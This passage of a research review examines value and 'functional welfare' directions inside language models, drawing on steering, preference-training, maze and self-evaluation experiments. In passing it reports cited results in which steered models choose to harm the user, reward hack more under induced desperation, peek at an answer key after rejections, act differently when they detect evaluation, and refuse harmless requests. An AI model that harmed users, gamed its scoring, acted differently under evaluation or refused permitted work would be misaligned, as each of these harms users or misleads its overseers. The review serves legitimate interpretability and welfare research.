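In the example, this is the mean over "and I absolutely loved it" minus the mean over "I just ate a sandwich". To read the value of any text, the researchers compare each token's hidden state h with the axis:

value = average over tokens of (h · v) / (‖h‖ × ‖v‖).

Each term is 1 if the hidden state and the axis point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

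The axis separated tokens after a rule was met from tokens before it was met with an AUROC above 0.95 at layers 21 and 22, when tested on 25 rules not used to build it. This result is weaker than it looks, because the tokens after the rule was met also come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked only position might do well too.

It is also unclear whether the change at the dash is a change in value. The player already knows the rule when this paragraph begins, so success is likely from the first word. If the chance of success rises from 95% to 100%, value hardly changes, but the requirement goes from unmet to met. The axis may therefore partly encode whether the requirement has been met, rather than how likely success is.

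The words associated with the axis are inconclusive. When Jiang and colleagues converted the axis into token scores, as if it were the model's final hidden state, the top 30 tokens included Chinese expressions for "figure out a way", "go further" and "bonus points". The researchers describe many of the top tokens as positive encouragement. But the highest-scoring token meant "other issues", the next meant "omission", and a few were fragments of names.

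### What the axis tracks in mathematics and code

The researchers then tested the axis on tasks unlike the game. They had Qwen answer 455 questions from the AIME mathematics competition and asked it whether it thought each answer was correct. When they inserted the reply themselves, the reading along the axis was higher on "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the reading was higher on "no", so the axis does not simply respond to agreement. They also sampled 100 replies per question. The reading over the last ten tokens before the reply distinguished questions where "yes" was the more common reply from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75.

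That result concerns the model's confidence. The paper doesn't report how well the axis predicts whether the AIME answers were actually correct.

The axis also tracked backtracking, in which a model stops to revise its work. Of 4,550 AIME solutions, 1,584 contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually". These solutions had lower average readings than the others at the same stage, so position in the text can't explain the difference. The reading also dropped sharply just before the phrase.

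For code, Jiang and colleagues compared correct solutions to 225 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, with four altered versions: one with bugs introduced by GPT-4, one with syntax errors, one with the lines shuffled, and one with the variable names replaced by single letters. The average reading was lower for all four, by 1.05 standard deviations for shuffled lines, 0.69 for single-letter names, and less for bugs and syntax errors.

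Renaming variables makes a program harder to read but doesn't change its results. The axis therefore responded more strongly to a change that left the program correct than to one that broke it. Shuffled lines and single-letter names both make code look unusual, so the axis may partly track how probable or well written the text is, as well as whether the code will work.

### Pushing the estimate up and down

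The researchers then steered the model along the axis at layer 21 and asked it whether each of 400 unfinished AIME solutions would reach the right answer. Steering towards high value produced more "yes" replies, and steering towards low value produced fewer. The effect reversed when they asked whether the answer would be wrong. Steering towards high value also made the model backtrack less when solving problems, while steering towards low value made it backtrack more.

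On the LeetCode problems, steering toward high value produced programs with fewer lines, comments and type hints (labels stating what kind of data a variable holds). Steering toward low value produced longer programs with rambling comments. Steering at several neighbouring layers gave similar results.

These results don't show that steering made the answers better or worse. The paper includes three programs that the model wrote for one problem, under low-value steering, no steering and high-value steering. The problem is to decide whether repeatedly sorting parts of one string can turn it into another. Steering changed how much the model explained, but all three programs wrongly reject turning 84532 into 34852, which can be done by sorting "53" and then "843".

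Jiang and colleagues also report no comparison with random vectors of the same size. *Room to Reconsider* (2026), which studies how models respond when a user challenges their answer, found that random vectors changed how often the same model, Qwen3-8B, abandoned both right and wrong answers. A random vector would probably not reproduce the whole pattern on the value axis, especially the reversal when the question is inverted, but a change in backtracking alone is weak evidence that a vector represents success.

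The same paper found a direction in the smaller Qwen3-4B that made the model keep its answers. Raising a model's confidence in all its answers suppresses useful doubts as well as useless ones. Steering strongly along this direction reduced the rate of abandoning right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced the rate of correcting wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy stayed the same.

### A similar direction in larger models

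In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) found a direction with effects similar to those of the value axis, though they did not test the value axis. They studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Each time a model proposed an answer during its reasoning, they prompted it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then calculated the direction by subtracting the average hidden state for 100 low ratings from the average for 100 high ones.

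They first added this vector at a single token, the last one of a proposed answer, and measured the probability that the next token would begin a revision, as "Wait" or "But" does. In a separate test, they applied a weak push towards confidence throughout the whole solution:

| Model | Revision probability, push towards confidence | Revision probability, push towards doubt | Length, whole solution steered | Accuracy, whole solution steered |
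|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | −22 points | +36 points | −15.2% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen 3 | −22 points | +42 points | −8.4% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | −34 points | +40 points | −20.0% | −1.2 points |

Average accuracy fell only slightly, partly because much of the checking was redundant. In about 87% of solutions, the model proposed only one answer but repeated it several times. The drop was larger on hard problems, with Olmo's AIME accuracy falling from 80.8% to 75.8%. Starting the steering only after 5,000 tokens recovered most of Olmo's lost accuracy, which suggests that doubt is most useful early on.

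Cheng and colleagues built a second direction by comparing the last proposed answer in each solution with the earlier ones. Steering along it changed the probability of revision about as much as steering along the value axis did, but hardly changed stated confidence. A direction can therefore make a model stop checking without representing confidence. Because the value axis changed both revision and stated confidence, it is a better candidate for representing confidence than if it had changed revision alone.

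Without steering, proposals with higher readings along the confidence direction were more likely to be final in Olmo and Qwen, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In the third model the correlation was zero, although steering worked there as well. In some solutions, the model stopped after a long search and gave an answer in which it still had low confidence, so reasoning doesn't always end because confidence is high.

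### Training a model to prefer a word

Jiang and colleagues tested whether preference training could shift readings on the value axis. They used DPO to train 50 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to choose one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list of four or five. Nothing in the DPO loss refers to value or to the axis.

To measure the effect, they used 160 prompts per model, placing each word on the list in turn as the model's answer and checking which gave the highest reading. They also trained ten models to avoid a word, choosing words that the axis had ranked highly before training.

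| Measurement | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses the preferred word | 27% | 88% |
| The preferred word has the highest value | 21% | 36.2% |
| The avoided word has the lowest value | 21.9% | 27.3% |

The preferred word's ranking rose in 44 of the 50 models. On average, the word ranked first on about 34 of 160 prompts before training and 58 after. The reading on the preferred word also rose when it appeared in ordinary sentences presented as the model's own text, by roughly 25 times as much as the readings on words the model had not learned to prefer.

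Preference training can therefore change an internal signal associated with confidence even though the objective doesn't target that signal, but the change is modest. The models chose the preferred word 88% of the time, yet in nearly two thirds of trials another word still had the highest reading on the axis, so their choices mostly depend on something other than this reading.

The effect of DPO also depended on where the word appeared. In ten of the models, DPO raised the share of trials in which the preferred word ranked highest from 24.1% to 35.9% when the word was in the model's answer, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when it was in the user's list. Steering the word in the user's list along the value axis did not make an untrained copy of the model choose it more often.

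Jiang and colleagues call a second direction the boundary axis, and it behaved differently. They built it by comparing the paragraph in which the player discovered the rule with the next paragraph, which follows the first +1. DPO raised the preferred word's ranking on this axis in both positions, and steering along the axis made the model choose that word 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. They suggest that the boundary axis represents how likely something is to earn the user's approval, while the value axis represents the model's confidence in its own course. If so, the model represents predicted approval and expected success separately, but the tests used only ten words.

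A simpler explanation of the DPO result is that the axis partly tracks how expected a word is. DPO makes the preferred word more probable in the model's answer, which alone would raise the word's value on an axis sensitive to probability. Comparing the preferred word with equally probable words would help separate the two explanations.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) found a related effect of DPO in a larger model, OLMo-2-32B. The paper steered the model along a direction for valence, meaning how positive or negative a state is, and measured how much the model's later choices changed. The direction's influence on these choices grew markedly during the DPO stage of training.

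### A word that makes programs shorter

Jiang and colleagues asked 20 of the trained models to solve the LeetCode problems and to include a given word when naming functions and variables. When the word was the model's preferred one, the programs had fewer lines, comments and type hints. Other words made little difference. Models trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs with more comments when they had to use it. Both effects match those of steering along the axis.

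In one of the paper's examples, a program has to calculate when the last of several ants walking along a plank falls off. If the plank has length 4, ants at positions 3 and 4 walk left, and ants at 0 and 1 walk right, the answer is 4. Told to use its preferred word, "vase", a model wrote a short program without comments that returns 1 because it swaps the two directions. Told to use "candle", the same model wrote a longer program with comments that returns 4. The shorter program reads as more assured even though it is wrong, but a single pair can't show that the preferred word caused the mistake, and the paper reports no accuracy figures for these programs.

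If the word did raise the model's estimate of success, that estimate was wrong about correctness, because calling a function "vase" doesn't make it work better. But a higher estimate would be right by the standard of the word-choosing task, where training had rewarded that word. The model would be applying one task's standard to another. Preference training could similarly attach high value to a phrase or style that judges like, which could mislead anyone who used the estimate to detect poor answers.

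However, the evidence that the estimate caused the shorter programs is indirect. The paper separately measures the axis on the preferred words in ordinary sentences and the length of the programs, then infers the connection from the steering results. Training might instead have taught the model to associate the preferred word with short answers. In the paper's example of the word-choosing task, the whole answer is a single word, so a model rewarded for answering just "vase" could have learned to write little whenever "vase" appears. Repeating the experiment with long answers in the training data would test this.

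### Fine-tuning, political questions and evaluations

Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers also raised the readings. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen on 80% of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and separately on 80% of ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. After training, value was higher for the reference answers to the remaining questions from the same set, but not for answers to MATH-500, a harder mathematics set. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as confidence growing with ability in the trained subject. But fine-tuning also makes answers in the style of the training set more probable, so this result too could reflect familiarity.

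In another test, they read the axis just before the model began answering each of 57,432 prompts from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). Requests to extract information from a supplied text made up 33% of the quarter of prompts with the highest readings and none of the lowest quarter. Open-ended requests made up 54% of the highest quarter and 72% of the lowest. Politically sensitive prompts were least common among the highest readings, and "is Taiwan China?" had one of the lowest readings. These patterns were nearly absent when the researchers applied the same axis to the base model.

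At this point the model has not written anything, so the variation between prompts counts against the idea that the axis encodes only "requirement already met". It is harder to say what the axis does encode. A low reading on a question about Taiwan could represent uncertainty about the answer, or an expectation that someone will disapprove of any answer. A request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake* also had one of the lowest readings, though it isn't obviously difficult.

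The last case study used a different model, Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter version of Llama. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned it on invented documents describing "Wood Labs" as a company that evaluates AI models, then trained it to write type hints when it was under evaluation. Jiang and colleagues built a value axis for the original Nvidia model as they had for Qwen, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on new rules. In the original model, mentioning Wood Labs barely changed the reading before an answer. In the fine-tuned model, the reading was about 0.7 standard deviations higher for prompts that mentioned Wood Labs than for prompts that mentioned deployment.

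Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher reading. The model may associate evaluation with reward, or it may represent more clearly what counts as success in an evaluation, namely writing type hints. Either way, the reading would depend on the standard the model had learned, not on whether its code was likely to work. The experiment also shows that the method works in a second, larger model, although all the steering and word-preference results come from Qwen3-8B.

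### Whether the estimate guides choices

A similar gap to the one between the axis and the models' choice of words appears in tasks with many steps. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models navigated a small grid in which they could see only adjacent squares, and shopped on a simulated website. Linear probes estimated the value of each available action from the models' hidden states. In the grid, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one at 34% to 58% of decisions, depending on the model. The reverse happened at less than 2% of decisions. On the website, only the probe was right at 40% to 44% of decisions, and only the model was right at 8% to 13%.

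Steering along the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects on these choices. Luo and colleagues had more success with a vector based on how hidden states normally vary with the values of the actions. With this vector, the smallest model's grid success rate rose from 14% to 30% and the largest model's from 59% to 68%. Part of the gain may come from a safeguard that replaced moves into known obstacles with the probe's best valid move. Random vectors of the same size did not consistently shift the models' preferences.

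The direction that best reveals an estimate of success may therefore not be the one through which the estimate affects behaviour. Kirin had the same problem with the looped model. Steering along directions that predicted success changed the outputs but did not make the model succeed more often. Those tests covered only six tasks for each direction, so they could have missed a small improvement.

Steering can also make a state seem more important than it is. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, review experiments on states such as frustration and distress, including one on a "functional welfare axis" with steering effects much like those of the value axis. They conclude that the states models enter naturally are weaker than those researchers create by steering. In one experiment they cite, adding a "pain" direction made models choose to harm the user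 in 25% to 75% of trials, but ordinary text that raised the reading along the same direction never did. The preferred-word experiment is less open to this objection because a word in the prompt changed the programs without any edit to the model's hidden states while it was running.

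## Whether training creates the representation or uses one from pretraining

Jiang and colleagues built the value axis in Qwen3-8B before they trained copies of the model to prefer a word, so the later training can't have created the axis. But Qwen3-8B is an assistant that its developers had already trained well beyond next-token prediction, and the axis could have come from any stage of that training.

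If preference training or reinforcement learning creates the representation of how well an answer is going, a base model should lack it. Steering the base model should then not produce doubt or revision, and probes should detect little beyond the difficulty of the question. Alternatively, pretraining may build the representation because it helps predict human text, and later training may connect it to the model's behavior. In that case, a base model should contain nearly the same direction as the finished assistant, respond to steering along it, and need little training to report on its own answers. This explanation would also avoid the objection that preference training involves too few updates to build something so sophisticated.

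Pretraining could also produce a crude version of the representation that later training refines, so it matters how large an effect is in base models as well as whether there is one.

### Why predicting text might teach a model to recognise poor work

Human text is full of poor work and people's reactions to it. A programmer posts a solution on a forum, and the next person writes "Thanks, that worked" or "This crashes on an empty list". Teachers mark essays, and mathematicians find and correct errors in their own proofs. To predict what comes next, a model needs some estimate of the quality of the work it has just processed.

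Suppose half the solutions on a forum draw a complaint. A model that can't tell good solutions from bad ones gives a complaint a probability of 0.5 each time, so its average surprisal is 0.69 nats. A model that gives one outcome a probability of 0.8, and is right 80% of the time, has an average surprisal of 0.50 nats. Pretraining favours the second model. The difference affects only a few tokens per discussion, but the training text contains a vast number of discussions.

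In pretraining, a complaint can follow a poor solution, so the model predicts the text better if its hidden state at the end of the solution represents the solution's quality. Single-turn preference training lacks this pressure because the text ends with the answer.

This argument concerns other people's work, but it may also apply to a model's own answers, because they join its input like any other text. A more serious limit is that the model learns to predict people's reactions, which don't always match an answer's quality. If everyone on a forum believes a myth, an answer that repeats it will earn thanks, and an estimate learned from such text would rate the answer highly. Reactions also differ from person to person. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that pretraining text describes people who are crushed by failure, people who are energised by it and people who barely notice it.

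In a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, base models judged their own answers, which supports the hypothesis that later training uses a representation from pretraining. Newer base models are a less clear test. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of evaluating base models, notes that their pretraining data often include instruction-following examples, whether or not developers added them deliberately.

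### Rewards for neutral emoji

Good answers read differently from bad ones, so ordinary preference training can't separate the effect of a reward from the effect of the text it rewards. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, tried to remove this difference by training models in a maze of emoji with no obvious emotional associations. On each turn, the model moved in one of four directions. Landing on a triangular ruler was rewarded, landing on a card index was punished, and receipts marked the ordinary path. Africa's replication, *functional-wellbeing*, lists the rewards as +20 for the ruler, −10 for the card index and −0.1 for each ordinary step.

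Han and colleagues then averaged the hidden states for moves that led to each kind of tile. If g, b and n are the averages for good, bad and neutral tiles, the two directions are

reward direction = g − (b + n) / 2,

punishment direction = b − (g + n) / 2.

The researchers repeated the experiment with the rewarded and punished emoji exchanged, in case the model had learned from text that people like rulers slightly more than card indexes. The effects followed the reward rather than the emoji. They also held across model families, sizes and reinforcement learning algorithms. The main algorithm was a variant of GRPO, which doesn't train a critic, so a critic's loss can't explain the effects.

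### Are the two directions really opposites?

After maze training, the reward and punishment directions pointed in nearly opposite ways. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, repeated the training and compared the cosines, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means at right angles:

| Qwen3-4B | Most opposed layer | Mean over all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Before maze training | −0.573 | +0.155 |
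| After, original experiment | −0.947 | −0.210 |
| After, replication | −0.948 | −0.128 |

Some of this opposition comes from the formulas themselves. Each subtracts the other outcome, so the directions tend to oppose each other whatever the model represents. If the three averages were equally far apart, as they might be for three unrelated categories, the cosine would be −0.5. The value of −0.573 before training and the average of −0.54 that Africa found in the late layers of a trained Qwen3-4B are therefore unremarkable.

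Han and colleagues checked for this by subtracting only the neutral average, which gives the directions g − n and b − n. If the three averages were equally far apart, these directions would have a cosine of +0.5, but they were still opposed. The neutral average lay somewhere between the other two, though not on the straight line joining them.

Arithmetic also doesn't easily explain the change during training. In Africa's run with the larger Qwen3-14B, the late-layer cosine went from +0.15 early in training to −0.86, close to the original experiment's value of about −0.85. In a Llama model that never mastered the maze, it ended at +0.09. So the opposed directions seem to develop as a model learns which tile to seek and which to avoid.

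### Effects outside the maze

Han and colleagues steered models along these directions on tasks unrelated to mazes. The punishment direction made models express uncertainty, describe themselves negatively, refuse harmless requests and backtrack excessively. It also raised the probability of tokens associated with failure and impossibility. The reward direction had the opposite effects. They call the line between the two directions a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well things are going for the system relative to its goals. They do not claim that the system feels anything.

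The axis also tracked correctness on mathematics problems and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. Correct answers had higher readings along the reward direction, and wrong answers had higher readings along the punishment direction. This could happen only because models are more confident when they are right, so Han and colleagues compared answers within bands of similar confidence. If the axis encoded only confidence, correct and wrong answers within a band would have almost the same average reading. The difference persisted within the bands, so the axis carries some information about correctness that confidence does not.

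That information may still be about the topic or difficulty of the questions. Only comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would rule this out.

Han and colleagues extracted the directions from moves that end on a good or bad tile. Answers can be slightly poor or very poor, so it also matters whether the reading rises steadily with the total reward of a whole run. Han expected the reading to follow total reward but had not tested this when a reader asked.

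*desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* raises the separate problem that the axis combines the monitoring of success with reactions that go beyond what a failure warrants, such as refusing a harmless request after getting a sum wrong. Steering along the axis changes both, so a rise in refusals is poor evidence that the model has detected a particular mistake.

### Why the original model's response suggests recruitment

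Han and colleagues also added the directions from maze-trained models to the original models, which had never processed the maze. The steering had the same effects on expressed mood, confidence, backtracking and refusals. Maze training can't explain how the original models responded, because it had changed only the trained copies. The copies must have learned to represent maze outcomes along a direction that already affected these behaviours.

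In the original models, the axis did not distinguish good maze moves from bad ones. This is expected if training recruits an existing representation, since only the trained copies had learned which emoji mattered. Directions calculated from the original models' maze activations also had little relation to positive and negative emotions, while those from the trained copies clearly separated the two.

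Critics have objected that steering a model until it shows signs of low welfare demonstrates only that researchers can produce those signs. This weakens the claim that models enter such states naturally, but it doesn't explain why a direction learned from rulers and card indexes would make an untrained model doubt its mathematics.

A model that has never been in the maze may still have had preference training. The Qwen3-4B model in the replications, for example, had already been trained as an assistant. Han and colleagues report the same effects in base models, which is evidence that the axis predates all such training. Jhaveri and colleagues cite a similar result for a "pain direction", which separated its two kinds of text about as well in base models as in assistants, and as well in models with 2 billion parameters as in models with 72 billion.

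### What later training adds

A direction can exist in a base model but have little effect on its behavior. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* reports an example in OLMo-2-32B. The researchers steered the model along a valence direction while it processed passages about one of two meaninglessly named zones, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. The steering hardly affected the base model's choice, and its influence grew mainly during DPO. The direction itself was almost identical at all four training stages, from the base model to the finished assistant, with cosines close to 1, so training mainly changed how the model used it.

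Li and colleagues found a comparable change in the maze. In their version, a wind carried the model onto a tile worth +15 or −15 points whatever it did, and in half the runs a message announced the outcome three steps ahead. Before maze training, steering along the direction that separated good outcomes from bad ones changed 3.8% of the model's moves, compared with at most 1% for random directions. But removing the direction from three layers reduced the announcement's effect on the model's moves by only 2% before training and by 19% afterward. After training, the direction also predicted the reward remaining in a run much better, and its contribution to the explained variance rose from 3% to 38%.

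Li and colleagues also questioned what the direction represents. They fitted it to announced runs that ended with a message stating the change in score, where its AUROC was 0.83. On unannounced runs that ended with the same message, its AUROC was 0.58. The model had the same information about the outcome in both cases, so the reading depended partly on how that information arrived. Maze training reduced this dependence but did not remove it. If the functional welfare axis behaves the same way, two equally poor answers could produce different readings because the user had warned the model about one of the questions. But Li and colleagues used a different maze and contrast from Han and colleagues, so the result may not apply to that axis.

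Other evidence suggests that later training also changes what a model represents. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using probes that predict correctness before the answer begins. The AUROCs were 0.61 to 0.87 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.50 to 0.63 for the Llama base models, and the average gap between paired models was 0.08. AUROCs rose more for the base models after the first token. One possible reason is that a base model could equally well follow a question with another question or a joke, so it would have less of an answer to evaluate in advance. Similarly, value-axis readings taken before an answer varied with the type of request in the finished Qwen model but hardly at all in the base model.

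### Whose success the axis tracks

A base model can write as a delighted winner or a despairing student, and to do so convincingly it must somehow represent how things are going for that character. Later training makes it write mostly as one character, the assistant. Butlin suggests that modelling a persona may matter more than reinforcement learning. If so, a low reading after a failed proof would represent things going badly for the assistant in the text, and rewards would matter mainly because they shape the character the model portrays.

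Han and colleagues found that their effects largely persisted when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. This fits the persona explanation, because examples of a character who heads for one emoji and avoids another could be enough to produce the effects without any reward. The OLMo experiment also fits that explanation. Steering the model during passages about visits by someone called Maya moved the model's own choice of zone about as much as steering it during its own visits. The ratio of the two effects was between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models. The steered state seems to have become a good or bad property of the zone that any character could use when choosing.

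The maze provides no clear support beyond that. If the trained models portrayed a character who wanted rulers, one might expect them to favour rulers elsewhere. Han asked the models about the emoji outside the maze task, and the results were unclear. Han took this as a sign that the models had no such liking, but the test was not rigorous.

The persona explanation is a version of the recruitment hypothesis, because the ability to portray characters comes from pretraining. But it implies that the representation tracks a character's success at its goals, which can differ from the quality of the writing. If a user asks for the worst possible opening sentence of a novel and the model writes a dreadful one, the assistant has succeeded. A representation of the assistant's success should therefore give a high reading, while a representation of literary quality should give a low one.

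A character can also react to a failure that it didn't detect on its own. Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected answers from Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Kumaran and colleagues found an evaluation after the answer. The rejections made the model express more frustration and raised the rate at which it looked at an answer key by 38 percentage points. In an experiment by Anthropic researchers, steering a model towards desperation raised its rate of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, from 5% to 70%. These results show that representations of failure and distress can change how a model approaches a task. But neither model had to detect a failure itself, because the user rejected the answers in the first experiment and the researchers induced the desperation in the second.

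### Predicting a judge's scores

Most of these experiments use tasks with a definite right answer or a fixed reward. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, tested whether a base model can also assess open-ended answers, such as advice and explanations. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base a few examples of the format and had it answer a request, then score its own answer from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 scored the same answer without access to the self-scores. The agreement between them is

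calibration = (1 − average difference / 9)²,

where the average is over the five scores. If the model's scores differ from the judge's by 1.8 points on average, calibration is 0.64. If they match exactly, it is 1.

Before any special training, Qwen's average calibration was 0.63 on HelpSteer2, a collection of prompts with human ratings, and between 0.50 and 0.70 on three other sets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability to predict the judge is largely present after pretraining.

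The figures are less impressive than they look, because a model can earn a fair score without evaluating its answer. If a judge's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 9, random guesses would score about 0.4 on average, and always guessing 5 would score about 0.5. Two of the paper's examples illustrate the problem. When asked what type of rifle an AK-47 is, the base model wrongly called it a bullpup, a design with the magazine behind the trigger. When asked why the browser window in Anki, a flashcard program, kept closing, it suggested clearing a web browser's cookies.

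| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-scores, both answers | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Judge, rifle answer | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge, Anki answer | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The model gave both answers the same five scores. On the Anki question, it overrated helpfulness and correctness by 6 points each. Yet its calibration there was 0.47, only slightly below its 0.50 average on WildBench, one of the other sets.

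Zhang and colleagues also ranked the ten possible scores by the probability the base model gave each one. The judge's score was among the top five 77% of the time on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for a random ranking. A model could also beat 50% by having learned which scores judges usually give. The base model did best when the judge's score was in the middle of the range and worse at the extremes, as it would if it were guessing typical scores.

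Llama-3-8B-Base started lower, with a calibration of 0.50 on HelpSteer2 and below 0.4 on two of the other sets. It predates HelpSteer2, so its pretraining can't have included those ratings. The newer Qwen model's pretraining might have included them, which could explain part of its lead.

### Training only the scores

Zhang and colleagues then trained the models with a method they call Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE), which alternates two steps. The first is reinforcement learning with GRPO, using the reward

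reward = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × calibration,

where quality is the average of the judge's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. This step rewards better answers and more accurate self-scores at the same time.

The second step takes the model's newly written answers, replaces its self-scores with the judge's, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The loss covers only the five score tokens. For the rifle answer, the update would make a correctness score of 1 more probable after that text, without directly making the model more likely to call an AK-47 a bullpup again. The program also selects answers from across the range of scores so that the many middling ones don't dominate.

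The table gives Qwen's calibration after different kinds of training:

| Prompts | Base model | Reinforcement learning only | Masked step only | Both (SEE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.696 | 0.731 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.713 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| WildBench | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.609 |

SEE used 160 different prompts, compared with about 5,000 for reinforcement learning alone. On HelpSteer2, SEE's gain is equivalent to reducing the typical error from about 1.8 points to 1.3.

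Calibration can rise because the answers improve while the self-scores stay the same. After SEE, the model described the AK-47 correctly and again gave itself 8 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and this time the judge roughly agreed. But on the Anki question, the trained model lowered its scores for helpfulness and correctness to 5, and the judge gave 5 and 4. The masked step on its own is more informative because it raised calibration on all four sets without improving the answers. Answer quality fell by 0.08 to 0.10 on three of the sets. Masking stops the loss from acting on the answer directly, but the answer can still change because it depends on the same weights as the scores.

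The model trained on only 160 prompts, but it went through them 15 times and wrote eight new answers to each prompt every time, giving the judge up to 19,200 answers to score. Although that is tiny compared with pretraining, it may be enough to learn a good deal about one judge's habits. Learning from so few prompts is therefore compatible with the model already having the ability from pretraining, but it doesn't show that the model learned little new.

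### Is predicting a judge the same as judging quality?

The trained model learned more than the habits of GPT-5.4. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the HelpSteer2 answers instead, SEE raised Qwen's calibration from 0.59 to 0.67, and with a Gemini model as judge, calibration rose from 0.65 to 0.71. This suggests that the self-scores track something the three judges' scores partly have in common.

Language models may also share biases, such as a preference for confident or well-organised prose, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare the self-scores with new human ratings. Two of the five scores, complexity and verbosity, do not measure how good an answer is. A model could predict verbosity fairly well from length alone, and this would raise calibration as much as an equal improvement in predicting correctness.

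The distinction between a judge's verdict and quality matters little for some standards, such as clarity. How clear an explanation is depends on its readers, so a model that accurately predicts the verdicts of many different readers has a good measure of clarity. The distinction matters more for facts that don't depend on readers, such as whether a dissertation title exists. A judge who accepts an invented title would train the model to score it highly for correctness.

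Researchers could test whether the self-scores represent predicted approval or correctness by collecting answers that the judge scores wrongly, including fluent falsehoods with high scores and true but awkward answers with low ones. If the self-scores matched the judge's scores on these answers, they would represent predicted approval, whereas if they matched the answers' actual correctness, the model would be applying a standard that the judge had failed to apply. Zhang and colleagues measured only the scores the model wrote and their probabilities. Reading the hidden states as well would show whether the model represents both predicted approval and correctness at once.
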